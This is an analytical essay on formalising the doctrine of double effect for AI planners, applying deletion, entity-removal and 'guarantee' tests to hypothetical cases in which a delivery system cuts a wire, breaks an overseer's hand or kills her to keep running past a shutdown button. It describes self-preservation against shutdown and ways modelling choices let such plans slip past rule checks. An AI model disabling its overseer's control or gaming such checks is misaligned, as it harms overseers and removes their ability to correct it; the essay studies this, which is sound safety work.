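The totals don't show what each effect contributes, so a designer would have to look elsewhere in the system, and the world model is an obvious place to start. If it represents causes step by step, it will contain a causal path from the broken hand to the unpressed button to the completed deliveries, but no path from the burned neck to the deliveries. A world model could instead predict the number of parcels directly from the plan. It could rank the plans just as well, but it would not represent what happened in between.

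The relevant causes are the ones the agent expected, which are in its model, rather than the ones in the world itself. Roughley shows why using the actual causes would be a mistake. Suppose the strategic bomber destroys the munitions plant, but the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths, which played no part in the bomber's plan. The deaths then turn out to be the means of ending the war. If that made the bombing impermissible, the same bombing, with the same deaths, would have been permissible had it achieved nothing.

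But a world model has no goal. It contains the causal chain from the broken hand to the deliveries whether or not anyone wants the parcels to arrive. To find what the plan is for, we have to know which features affect its score and whether each one raises or lowers it. In the case of the lorry outside the hospital, the designers added a penalty for waking patients, so the noise affected the route's score, but only by lowering it. On Roughley's account, an agent aims at the features that count in favour of the package, so the program aimed at the short journey and accepted the noise.

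Most means have no value of their own in the score. A broken hand and a burned neck both add nothing, or both subtract if there is a penalty, but only the broken hand leads to something the score rewards. Combining the score with a causal model therefore gives a workable first definition: a means is an effect on a predicted causal path to a rewarded feature. The planning program and the causal diagrams discussed later develop this idea by testing what would happen to the goal if an effect were absent or fixed.

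The definition is still too generous in some cases. In an example of Bennett's that Delaney discusses, a department chairman promotes a brilliant colleague to keep her happy. He also expects the promotion to discourage a merely competent colleague so much that he leaves, which will make her happier still. On Bennett's reading of double effect, the chairman may go ahead only if the happiness she would get from the departure is not part of his motivation. A person can perhaps foresee that extra happiness without being motivated by it. But a score that rewards her happiness includes both gains, and neither the score nor the world model marks one as the reason for the promotion and the other as a welcome extra.

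Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, raises the same difficulty about the bombers. Suppose both pilots want to weaken the enemy. Both believe that killing the children would be enough, and that destroying the munitions would be too, and both know that they cannot do one without the other. Di Nucci asks what makes their intentions different if their motives and causal beliefs are the same. He answers that a terror bomber who sets out to kill children, when he believes that destroying the munitions would work as well, has violated a duty to choose the better of two methods. This duty, and not double effect, would explain why he is worse than the other pilot. Defenders of double effect might reply that choosing to kill the children as his method is the same thing as intending their deaths. This reply works only if the pilot's choice has some structure beyond his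 motives and beliefs.

In a machine, that structure could lie in the search procedure. Two programs could have the same world model and score plans the same way, but search differently. The first lists every sequence of actions, predicts the result of each and returns the one with the highest score. It never selects a step for the sake of another step. The second works backwards from the goal. The lorry must still be running in the evening to complete the deliveries, so no shutdown signal may arrive, and cutting the wire would prevent the signal from arriving. The program records that the cut meets this precondition, and continues until it has a step to meet each precondition. It then predicts the plan's other effects and calculates the score.

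The second program's record resembles Rozeboom's conditional intention. The program gives each step a purpose before comparing the plan with its rivals, and it counts side effects only later, when it chooses between plans by their totals. If this program burned out the circuit, its record would list the surge as what stops the signal and would give no purpose for the burned neck. The program could also represent Bennett's chairman by recording the first route to his colleague's happiness and including the second only in its predictions.

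It would be strange, though, if the moral verdict depended on this difference. Both programs may cut the same wire at the same moment for the same expected gain, yet on this account only the second cuts it as a means. A company that wanted its system to satisfy a rule against harmful means could use the first kind of search, which keeps no record of purposes to check. A trained neural network may search in some other way or not at all. The record is good evidence of means where it exists, but a designer also needs a test for systems without one.

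### When the plan goes wrong

Bratman's third role provides such a test because it concerns what an agent does when the result does not occur. If a system searches again whenever something changes, it will make further choices, even if it lists every plan and keeps no records. Those choices show which effects its earlier plan depended on.

In the cut-wire case, the overseer notices the fault and has the wire mended at noon. With half the day left, leaving the button alone scores 4 and cutting the wire again scores 5, so the system cuts it again. If she installs a second switch, the system disables that too if doing so raises its score overall. The disabled button was clearly a means. Her loss of control is a little different, because the system keeps her from stopping it only while there is some chance that she will. If she went home and nobody else could press the button, both options would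 score 5, and the system would have no reason to cut the mended wire.

In the shared-line case, suppose her medical device has a spare battery and she survives. The button still doesn't work, so the system continues its deliveries. It would act again only if she began to repair the line, and then only to keep the button from working. By this test, her death in the original case was a side effect.

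Delaney describes a case that complicates this verdict. A pilot wants to destroy a weapons cache. To decide whether to turn back and bomb again, he checks whether the civilians nearby are dead. Their deaths serve his purpose only as evidence that his bombs have hit. Delaney thinks the plan may be objectionable because the pilot is using the civilians to guide the attack.

A machine could do something similar. If the system had no sensor on the button's circuit, it might read the overseer's heart monitor instead and treat a heartbeat as a sign that the line was still live. With the spare battery keeping her alive, it would keep cutting the line, and might look for other places to cut it. It would stop only when she died, even though her death contributes nothing to the deliveries. One could call this a false result of the test, since the system is only mistaken about whether the line is live.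 I think a designer should still want to know about it, because the system will behave like one that is trying to kill the overseer.

In the incapacitation case, the overseer pulls her hand away in time, and the door closes with her unhurt but outside the room, where she cannot reach the button. The system does not open the door and try again to injure her hand. If the door instead breaks her left hand and she reaches for the button with her right, the system acts again, although it has already injured her. It responds to whether she can press the button, and it stops trying to injure her once she can't. It would have a reason to delay a doctor who could restore the use of her hand, but not one who could only relieve the pain.

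The test can also fail to detect a means. After the first cut, the overseer might post a guard by the wire, so that the drawbacks of cutting it again would outweigh the benefits. The system would then leave the mended wire alone, but that wouldn't show that the first cut was a side effect. Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps a goal until one of a few fixed conditions holds, whereas an optimizer abandons a step as soon as another plan has a higher total. To use the test, a designer would have to restore the wire and keep the drawbacks of cutting it and the chance of a press as they were. For fatal acts, the designer would have to run the test in a simulation, where the overseer can be made to survive each time.

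### The narrow means again

With these precautions, replanning answers the package problem for many systems. An optimizer that chose a whole plan, including the burned neck, will still replan if the circuit stays live but not if the neck isn't burned, so we need not say that it intends everything in the plan.

But the means found in this way are very narrow. The system that breaks the overseer's hand needs only that she not press, so by the replanning test her injury is a side effect. The deaths that the potholers cause are also side effects by this test. So are those caused by Bratman's terror bomber, since he would have no reason to fly a second raid if the children only seemed to be dead. The three roles distinguish him from the strategic bomber only if we have already described his means as killing the children rather than making them seem dead, because under the second description neither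 pilot counts as intending the deaths.

A planner's records have the same weakness, which here depends on how the world model divides up events. Suppose the model derives "cannot press" from "hand broken". The planner will then record the broken hand as supplying the precondition, and a rule against harmful means will catch it. Another model might list "cannot press" and "hand broken" as two separate effects of closing the door. The first effect then supplies the precondition, and the injury is a side effect. For this door and this overseer, both models predict the same events and give the same totals.

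If designers chose between systems by their scores and rejected any plan with a means recorded as harmful, they would tend to end up with the second kind of model, because it rules out fewer high-scoring plans. They could require the model to treat "cannot press" as a harm whenever the overseer's inability consists in having a broken hand. Fitzpatrick's constitutive relation would justify that requirement, but someone would still have to write it into the model and decide how it applies to an overseer whom the system has made unconscious.

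## The trolley problem in a planning program

In a planning program, someone has to decide explicitly whether "hand broken" and "cannot press" are one fact or two, because the program cannot run until every fact is listed. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines a test for whether a harm in such a program's plan is a means. The test deletes an effect from the finished plan and checks whether the goal still comes about. It doesn't depend on how the program found the plan, so it also works for a planner that keeps no record of its purposes.

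### The switch and the footbridge

A planning task in their format has five parts:

- **Variables**, each with a list of possible values. A fact is a variable with one of its values, such as "man: dead".
- **A starting state and a goal.** The goal is one or more facts that must be true at the end.
- **Actions** the agent can take. An action may have preconditions, and some of its effects may occur only in certain circumstances.
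- **Outside events**, which happen at fixed times if their conditions hold, whatever the agent wants.
- **Moral values**, which are positive, negative or zero numbers for facts and for the agent's actions.

The value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the facts that are true at the end. An action has its own value, which can differ from the value of its effects, so a modeller can mark lying as bad even when a lie does no harm.

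The two examples are based on Foot's tram case. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever and diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. The bystander's only action is to move the lever. The trolley's advance is an outside event. It first moves the trolley onto the track the lever selects, then kills whoever is there. The survival of the five is worth 5 points and their death −5, while the one man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever therefore gives a total of 4, and doing nothing gives −4.

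In the second example, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge. The push has a single effect, changing the man from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". At the next step, the trolley kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The totals are again 4 and −4, but Lindner and colleagues also give the push a value of −1 because they assume that pushing someone off a bridge is bad in itself.

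Under the deletion test, a fact is a means to a goal if the plan achieves the goal but would fail to do so if that fact were deleted from the effects of some set of the plan's actions. If the deletion makes a later action impossible, the test skips that action and continues with the rest of the plan. In the footbridge case, deleting "dead on the track" from the effects of the push leaves the man on the bridge, and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means. In the switch case, the five survive whether or not the man on the side track dies, so his death is a side effect.

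The test considers sets of actions because several actions can have the same effect. Suppose a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that somebody can see an object. Deleting "room lit" from either action alone changes nothing, but deleting it from both leaves the object in the dark. Deleting an effect from every action would not always work either. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, the light ends up as it started, and deleting the effect of both presses gives the same result. The test detects the effect only when it deletes it from one press.

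Lindner and colleagues then define double effect for a whole plan. A plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. No action in the plan has a negative value.
2. At least one goal fact has a positive value.
3. No goal fact has a negative value.
4. No harmful fact that is true at the end is a means to a goal fact.
5. The facts true at the end have a total value above zero.

Pulling the lever meets all five conditions, but pushing the man fails the first and fourth. Under the second and third conditions, the program's stated goal counts as its intention, so the fourth is needed to rule out any harm the agent uses as a means to that goal.

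The fifth condition is weaker than the traditional requirement of proportion because it can be met even when the agent could have reached the same goal with less harm. If the bystander also had a brake that would save all six people, pulling the lever would still be permissible.

### What it costs to check a plan

Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a given plan against their double-effect rule is co-NP-complete. In this class of problems, a "no" answer always has a short proof. To show that a plan breaks the fourth condition, one can delete the harmful fact from a chosen set of actions, rerun the plan and see that the goal fails. A "yes" answer has no such shortcut in general, because one has to rule out every set of actions. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, so most computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case.

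Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this kind of growth with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion possible salads, and a person judging one per second would need about 34 years to find the best. Similarly, if a harmful effect occurs in thirty of a plan's actions, the obvious method may have to rerun the plan about a billion times.

But these are worst cases. If only one action causes the harm, one deletion is enough, and a plan to stop an overseer from pressing a button will seldom injure her repeatedly. A plan in which a lorry wakes the same neighbourhood at thirty stops could be harder to check, because the harm occurs in many actions.

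Utilitarianism, as Lindner and colleagues define it, permits a plan only if the agent could not have reached a better final state. Checking this is PSPACE-complete. It needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but known methods can take exponentially long, and most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE are harder than any in co-NP. The check is hard because it compares the plan's outcome with everything else the agent could have done, which is as hard as planning from scratch. Double effect is easier to check because it requires examining only the plan itself. This is partly because their version omits the search for a less harmful alternative, and a designer who restored that requirement would have to search through other plans again.

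### On the track, and dead

The verdict on the footbridge case depends on treating "dead on the track" as one fact. The man's body stops the trolley, and his death does not help stop it. Lindner and colleagues do not try splitting "dead on the track" into two facts, but their definitions are exact enough to calculate the result.

We can give the man one variable for where he is and another for whether he is alive. The push now has two effects, "on the track" and "dead", and the trolley kills the five if he is still on the bridge. His death still subtracts 1 point, and his position has no value either way. If we delete "dead" from the push, he lies alive on the track, the trolley stops and the five survive, so his death is no longer a means. Deleting "on the track" makes the plan fail, so his position is a means, but it isn't harmful and the fourth condition doesn't apply to it. If the push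 itself also has a value of zero, the plan meets all five conditions with the same total of 4.

Representing the man's position and health as two variables builds the potholers' excuse into the data structure. This does not change or misdescribe what happens to him, and many programmers would prefer it to using one variable because a person's position and health can vary separately.

A modeller could keep the value of the push at −1, and the first condition would then forbid it. But the modeller would have decided, before running the test, that pushing people off bridges is wrong. Delaney called this backsolving. The ban on harmful means would not affect the verdict.

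Modeling the story more faithfully creates another difficulty. The man presumably lands on the track alive, and the trolley kills him. His death is then an effect of an outside event, but the definition deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, so a harm that only an outside event causes can never count as a means, whatever part it plays in the plan. This was also true of the man on the side track, but it made no difference there because the five would have survived without his death.

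The most promising repair is to count "on the track" as harmful too, since a man in front of a trolley is in mortal danger. If this subtracts another point, the total falls to 3 and the plan fails the fourth condition. McMahan's version of double effect supports this repair, because it covers intended effects that the agent believes will cause serious harm. A program could find such facts automatically by checking which ones lead to a death in the model.

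That search would go too far, however. In the switch case, the lever's new position is a means of saving the five, and it also leads to the death of the man on the side track. A rule against using any fact that leads to a death would forbid pulling the lever. McMahan avoids this by asking about effects on the victim, and a lever's position is not an effect on anybody. But the planning format has no label for facts about people. It represents both the lever and the man as variables, so someone would have to label the difference by hand.

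### The button in the same format

The button cases need one outside event, which is the overseer's attempt to stop the lorry at noon. The format has no probabilities, so she is certain to try. The lorry stops if the button works and she is able to press it. The goal, worth 5 points, is that the lorry is still running in the evening, and no action has a value of its own. The table shows the results of the deletion test for each case, which are also calculated from the published definitions.

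| Case | Effects of the system's act | Effect deleted | The lorry at noon | A means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-wire | "Button disabled" | "Button disabled" | Stops | Yes |
| Incapacitation, one fact | "Overseer injured", which by itself rules out a press | "Overseer injured" | Stops | Yes |
| Incapacitation, two facts | "Hand broken" and "unable to press" | "Hand broken" | Keeps running | No |
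| Incapacitation, in sequence | "Hand broken", which then causes "unable to press" | "Hand broken" | Stops | Yes |
| Shared-line | "Button disabled" and "overseer dead" | "Overseer dead" | Keeps running | No |
| Shared-line | "Button disabled" and "overseer dead" | "Button disabled" | Keeps running | No |

The cut-wire case is the simplest. The disabled button is a means, and whether the plan is permissible depends on the button's value. The plan passes if that value is zero but fails the fourth condition if it is −1, even though the total is still 4. A designer can therefore protect the overseer's control by giving the disabled button a negative value. But the designer can easily lose this protection by attaching the −1 to a separate fact, "overseer has lost control". If the noon event depends only on the button, deleting that fact leaves the lorry running. The loss of control then counts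 as a side effect, even though it consists in the disabling of her only button.

In the incapacitation case, the deletion test gives different results for the two-fact version and the sequence, as a planner's own records would. The sequence seems the better model of an actual broken hand, since the injury is why she can't press. But if the door also pins her arm, the two-fact version may be better. The test can't help the modeller choose between them, because it takes the causal structure as given.

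The shared-line result is stranger because none of the effects of cutting the line count as a means, even though cutting it is the system's whole method of avoiding shutdown. The overseer's death counts as a side effect, as it probably should. But the disabled button is not a means either, because a dead overseer couldn't press a working one.

This creates a problem for the designer who gave the disabled button a value of −1. The rule forbids cutting the wire when the overseer is unharmed, but the fourth condition no longer applies if the cut also kills her. If her death is valued at −1, as one man's death is in the trolley examples, the total is 3 and the plan is permissible. Any sensible value for her life would make the total negative, so the plan would fail the fifth condition, but adding a killing still should not make a rule about means easier to satisfy.

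The trouble comes from the test Lindner and colleagues use, which deletes several occurrences of one fact but never two different facts together. They handled the lamp and the candle by having both actions produce the same fact, "room lit". If they had written "lamp on" and "candle lit" instead, neither would have counted as a means to seeing the object, since either light alone was enough.

We could allow it to delete both the disabled button and the death. The overseer would then press the button at noon and the lorry would stop, so the two effects together are a means. It is less clear whether each one counts as a means. If every member of such a pair does, then so does her death, although the system gained nothing from it once the button was disabled. This odd result depends on her dying at once. If the medical device kept her alive until one o'clock, she could have pressed a working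 button at noon, so the disabled button would be a means and her death a side effect, as most people would expect.

### Harm that is over by evening

Only facts true at the end of the plan count as harm under the rule. Suppose the system sedates the overseer in the morning and she wakes at five, after the deliveries. The final state contains a healthy overseer and a running lorry, so no harm counts against the plan and it passes.

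Lindner and colleagues knew that their rules ignore harm that later heals, and they suggest that modellers add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true. Here the fact might be "overseer has been sedated". Adding it makes the harm count in the evening's total, but the fourth condition still doesn't catch it, because the remedy again splits one harm into two facts and the plan needs only one of them. Being asleep stopped her at noon, and she would have been asleep whether or not the model kept a record of it. The lorry still runs if the record is deleted, so the record is a side effect.

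### Taking the overseer out of the world

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, distinguish means from side effects by deleting people and objects instead of facts. On their definition, one effect is a mere side effect of achieving another if the second could still occur without the entities involved in the first. Otherwise, the first is a means to the second. When a thrown stone breaks a window, the throw is a means to the breakage because the window would not have broken without the stone.

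Their printed formula does not match this description. The program represents the world as a set of statements. The formula first picks out the statements that do not mention the entity, but then it subtracts these from the whole set, which leaves only the statements that do mention it. To test a man's death, it would therefore keep everything known about him and discard the rest of the world. The intended version is clear from the prose, and the correction is to keep the first group. (The formula also makes an effect that never happens count as a means. This does no damage, because the double-effect rule considers only effects that do happen.)

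The corrected definition gives the usual verdicts in the trolley problem, permitting diverting the trolley but not pushing someone in front of it. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version, two people are on the main track and a third is either on the side track or within reach of a push. If the third person were absent, diverting the trolley would still save the two, but there would be nobody to push and they would die. They checked both scenarios with an automated theorem prover, and the push failed only the clause about harmful means.

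This method also handles the footbridge case when the man's position and his death are separate facts. Both facts are about him, so removing him removes both, and the trolley doesn't stop. The modeller therefore can't make the push pass the test by dividing up what happens to the man. Someone who thinks the closeness problem comes mainly from overly fine descriptions might well prefer a test that removes people instead of facts.

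But the method fails when the victim is in the way. If the overseer did not exist, nobody would press the button at noon and the lorry would still be running in the evening. The method therefore classes both breaking her hand and killing her as side effects in every version of the button cases. It classes the trapped caver's death the same way, since the exit would be open without him, and even the disabling of the button, since a lorry without a button could not have received the signal. The method detects harm to people whose presence the plan needs, but it misses all harm to people who are obstacles to the plan. Quinn called this eliminative agency, and it is the kind an overseer with a shutdown button has most reason to fear.

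The method also makes the opposite mistake, counting a side effect as a means. Suppose the lorry's engine wakes the customer who is waiting for the parcel. Without a customer there could be no delivery, so the method counts waking him as a means of delivering the parcel, although a silent lorry would have delivered it just as well. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object.

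They sketch a different test for planners that list preconditions. One effect is a means to another if the first is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the second. The two actions need not be related. If a household robot boils a full kettle and then opens the curtains, the full kettle counts as a means to daylight. Lindner and colleagues object that the test ignores that different actions can serve different parts of a goal.

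Combining the deletion and entity-removal tests would catch more cases than using either alone. A rule that counted a harm as a means if it failed either test would forbid the footbridge push in both versions. It would still allow the system to break the overseer's hand if the model lists her injury and her inability as separate effects, because her injury passes the deletion test and her presence does not help the plan.

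A rule closer to Quinn's would do better. Suppose an action brings about some fact about a person, harmful or not, and the plan fails without that fact. If the action also leads to harm to that person, then under this rule the harm needs the stronger justification. In the two-fact version of the incapacitation case, the plan needs "unable to press", which is a fact about the overseer, and the door that produces it also breaks her hand. The rule also applies to the footbridge push, but not to pulling the lever, because the plan doesn't require the bystander to do anything to the man. One drawback is that the rule would also apply to Jack, who sent Sam out of the library. It would also need labels showing which facts concern which people, and a modeller could still get round it by writing "unable to press" as a fact about the button.

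### The goal as an input

Both methods depend on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a list of utilities is not enough to determine this. In their example, two self-driving cars with the same utilities face the same choice between hitting a human and hitting a dog, and both hit the dog. The second car, however, has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so they conclude that only the first complies with double effect. They also point out that winning a million dollars would have high utility for most people, but most people do not intend to win it, because they think the chance is too small.

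They therefore require a system to reveal its intentions before anyone can verify it. A planner with an explicit goal does this automatically. A system that only maximizes reward does not, so they suggest giving it separate goal states. One could ask a complete black box what it intends, but they note that this relies on the system to report honestly.

The deletion test requires a goal that is either met or missed, but an optimizer's score can rise or fall by any amount. The designer could perhaps choose a goal after the fact, such as "the lorry is running in the evening", but the verdict may then depend on the choice. If a burned-out circuit raises the lorry's chance of finishing from 80 to 100 per cent, it is needed for the lorry to be certain of finishing, but not for it to have some chance.

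### Work since 2019

Researchers have built few of these systems. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science. It lists three frameworks that apply double effect, including the two described here, and seven that apply utilitarianism.

The Freiburg group has worked on several related methods. *Felix Lindner Publications* lists a 2020 journal version of the work on action plans and an earlier formal model, by Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen, of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. That model represents people as well as actions, goals and causal influence, and its rule concerns how an action affects each person, which is information the ordinary planning format lacks. Lindner and Bentzen also report that their method does not satisfactorily handle one of Kant's own cases.

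Checking a finished plan does not settle what to do if the plan is unacceptable. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project that two of the Freiburg researchers supervised, tests several ways of generating acceptable plans. It uses the simpler principle of doing no harm, which does not require the planner to separate means from side effects.

*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) added a human moderator who can propose a change to a plan. The system builds the proposed alternative, checks both plans against a chosen principle and explains how the verdicts differ. In the paper's example, a care robot's goal is to get an elderly man, Frank, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. The system explains that the plan to lie is impermissible because lying to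 Frank is bad, while the plan to beg is permissible because begging is not.

That explanation only repeats the values that the modeller gave to lying and begging. Explanations could be more useful in the button cases, where a moderator could ask for a plan that leaves the overseer's hand alone. This would bring back a little of the search for less harmful alternatives that the 2019 rule leaves out. She might also learn that the system had approved the door because the broken hand was not a means, which would give her reason to check how the modeller had listed the facts. Krarup and colleagues had not yet tested whether people find such explanations helpful.

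## The coffee robot in a causal diagram

The deletion test removes an effect from the plan a system chose. The reverse test adds the effect to a plan the system rejected, without changing anything else. If the rejected plan would then have been just as good, the effect was reason enough to prefer the chosen one. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build a definition of intention on this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their simplest example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would not want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

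They also apply the idea to a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has to get beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching the robot off before the coffee is ready. A causal influence diagram can represent this situation as a graph in which squares stand for decisions, circles for events and diamonds for utility, which here serves as an optimizer's score. Arrows show what affects what. Here they run from the robot's decision to the beans, the machine and the robot staying switched on, from these three to the coffee, and from the coffee to the robot's utility. Each node except the decision has a rule for working out its value from the nodes that point to it, with probabilities for anything the diagram leaves out.

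A causal diagram can describe either the world or an agent's beliefs about it, and what the agent intends depends on its beliefs. If a system's model leaves out the fact that the shutdown line also powers the overseer's medical device, the system cannot intend to kill her by cutting the line.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

If somebody had already filled the machine with beans, the robot could do just as well with a plan that skipped that step. The same is true of running the machine and resisting shutdown, so the robot intends all three. Bob, by contrast, burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would be no less keen to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend its destruction.

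The full definition allows for agents with several reasons. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set, Y, that meets two conditions. The first is an inequality, in which EU stands for expected utility:

> EU(chosen plan) ≤ EU(alternative plan, with Y as the chosen plan would make it)

In words, guaranteeing Y under the alternative would make the alternative at least as good. The second condition is that no smaller subset of Y would be enough to do this. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax. Any two of these benefits would be reason enough to give, but one alone would not. If she were sure of two of them anyway, keeping her money would be at least as good as giving, but being sure of only one would not make it so. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. Her gift also signs her up for a newsletter,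 but the second condition excludes this because each pair is enough without it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already used nearly the same comparison in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) to find which variables an agent intends to affect. The comparison shows that a surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but it doesn't show whether he intends the patient to live or die. They therefore added a rule that the agent intends the best outcome it considers possible.

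Ward and colleagues show that this rule can pick the wrong outcome. In their example, a program recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program the most utility, but the program can't cause this. Under that rule, the program intends the user to watch only in the case where the user is asleep, and not when its own recommendations keep the user watching. The 2024 definition drops the rule about best outcomes and attaches intention to outcomes in particular circumstances. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome under this definition, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

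The reference to circumstances has an odd result in the cut-wire case that the paper does not discuss. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the overseer will want to press the button. The system cuts the wire as a precaution, but today she never wants to press it. If the button were guaranteed to be dead whenever she wanted to press it, leaving the wire alone would be just as good as cutting it. The smallest sufficient set of circumstances therefore leaves today out, so by the paper's definition the system did not intentionally disable the button today. Most people would say that it did, just as someone who locks a door intends to lock it even if no burglar comes. A designer who checks plans in advance can avoid this problem by asking whether the system intends the outcome in any circumstances.

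Two other features carry over from 2018. The first is that what an agent counts as intending depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He saves George. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George, but compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to spare his shoes. For the button cases, the natural alternative is to leave the button and the overseer alone.

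Under the definition, an agent can also fail to intend something it wants for its own sake. Suppose a student would study for good grades alone or for a job alone, and good grades will get her the job. Guaranteeing the grades guarantees both, so the smallest sufficient set leaves out the job, and she does not count as intending to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, but the definition does not require that variable. Similarly, an agent that wanted to harm someone might not count as intending the harm if it followed from something else the agent wanted.

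### A path through the outcome

Under the 2024 definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the outcome to the utility. Bob's decision has an arrow to Alice's car, but no arrow leads from the car to anything Bob cares about. The definition makes precise the suggestion that a means is an effect on a predicted causal path to something the score rewards.

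Ward and colleagues prove that the same condition governs instrumental control incentives, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Agent Incentives*. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if it could change its expected utility by changing how its decision affects that variable, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. In their main example, a program chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. This second path may give the program an incentive to change the user's opinions, which its designers do not want.

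The path is necessary for both an incentive and an intention, but it does not guarantee either. In any diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers makes the agent intend the outcome, and usually another choice does not. Still, the path is easy to check for before a system has made any plan. The cut-wire case has a path through the button, and the shared-line case also has one through the overseer's death, because whether she is alive affects whether she can press the button.

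### The overseer's death, calculated

Ward and colleagues do not discuss these cases, so the verdicts here are calculated from their definition. As in the planning program, the overseer is certain to try to stop the lorry at noon, and a lorry still running in the evening is worth 5 points.

In the shared-line case, cutting the line scores 5 and leaving it alone scores 0. Suppose the system leaves the line alone but the overseer is certain to be dead by noon anyway. Nobody presses the button, the lorry keeps running and the system scores 5. Guaranteeing her death makes leaving the line alone as good as cutting it, so her death counts as intended. The disabled button counts as intended by the same reasoning.

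If she dies only after the last delivery, the verdict changes, and the system intends to disable the button but not to kill her. Guaranteeing her death that evening does not stop her from pressing a working button at noon, so leaving the line alone still scores 0. Adding the disabled button to the set does not make her death intended, because the disabled button is enough on its own.

The table compares these results with those of the deletion test. "Guarantee test" is a short name for the definition in Ward and colleagues.

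| Case | Effect | Deletion test | Guarantee test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-wire | Button disabled | Means | Intended |
| Shared-line, death at once | Button disabled | Not a means | Intended |
| Shared-line, death at once | Overseer dead | Not a means | Intended |
| Shared-line, death after the deliveries | Button disabled | Means | Intended |
| Shared-line, death after the deliveries | Overseer dead | Not a means | Not intended |
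| Incapacitation, broken hand causes the inability | Hand broken | Means | Intended |
| Incapacitation, door causes each separately | Hand broken | Not a means | Not intended |

The tests give different results only when the overseer dies at once, because her death and the disabled button are then each enough to keep the lorry running, and neither is necessary. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the lamp and the candle are another example. The deletion test identifies effects that the plan needs, given everything else it does, while the guarantee test identifies effects that would have been enough without the plan.

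The guarantee test has one clear advantage over the planning program's rule, under which a ban on disabling the button stopped applying if the same act also killed the overseer. The guarantee test counts the disabled button as intended whether she lives or dies, so the ban still applies.

It is less clear that the system should count as intending her death. It would still have cut the line if her medical device had been on another circuit, so by the replanning test her death was a side effect. But nothing in the score or the world model marks disabling the button as the system's aim rather than her death, since each is worth 5 points. The guarantee test identifies outcomes that would have been reason enough to cut the line, and a person can have reason enough to do something without acting for that reason. If a system has no other record of its purposes, there may be nothing more to learn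 about which outcome it intended.

### A toll on the tunnel

A similar difficulty arises when one effect is only a small bonus. The lorry from the earlier example can take a tunnel that saves ten minutes but also blocks the shutdown signal. In this version, the saved time is worth 0.5 points and the blocked signal 0.2, both compared with the open road, and the tunnel may charge a toll. The next table, also a calculation, shows what the guarantee test implies at three tolls.

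| Toll | Tunnel's advantage over the road | What would make the road as good | Blocking the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | Only both effects together | Intended |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | The saved time | Not intended |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Either effect alone | Intended |

In every row, the lorry takes the tunnel and the blocked signal is worth the same. Yet a toll that has nothing to do with the signal makes the intention disappear, and a higher toll brings it back. It seems wrong that the toll should determine whether the system meant to block its overseer.

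The simpler check is whether the lorry would still take the tunnel if the signal reached inside, and it gives more sensible results. The lorry would still take the tunnel at the first two tolls, when the time saved outweighs the cost, but not at the third. This check shows whether blocking the signal made the difference to the choice. It would miss a system that always had another sufficient reason to interfere, such as a lorry that always found a tunnel that was also slightly quicker.

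### Facts that cannot vary separately

To use the guarantee test, we have to fix one outcome and let the others follow from the alternative plan. This works for the overseer's death and the button being disabled, because she could die while the button still worked. It does not work for "button disabled" and "overseer unable to use the button". If the system leaves the wire alone, the button works and she is at her desk, so she can use it. We could guarantee that she can't by imagining that somebody has tied her hands, but that is another event, and it would not show whether the system aimed at the loss of control that came from cutting the wire.

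People who build causal models know this problem. *Causal Models with Constraints*, by Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds. A standard causal model cannot include all three quantities and preserve that relation, because it would allow someone to set each to any value. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses the example of the hours in a day, which a person divides between work, exercise, sleep and everything else. Nobody can spend seven hours on each of the four. And if someone exercises more and works less, it is unclear whether she changed her exercise or her work.

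A modeller could avoid the problem by never using two variables for such closely tied facts. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) recommends this when the facts are logically related. For example, Martha cannot say hello loudly without saying hello. Following this advice, we would merge the disabled button and the overseer's loss of control into one variable, which would count as intended. We could likewise merge the trapped caver's death with his being blown to pieces.

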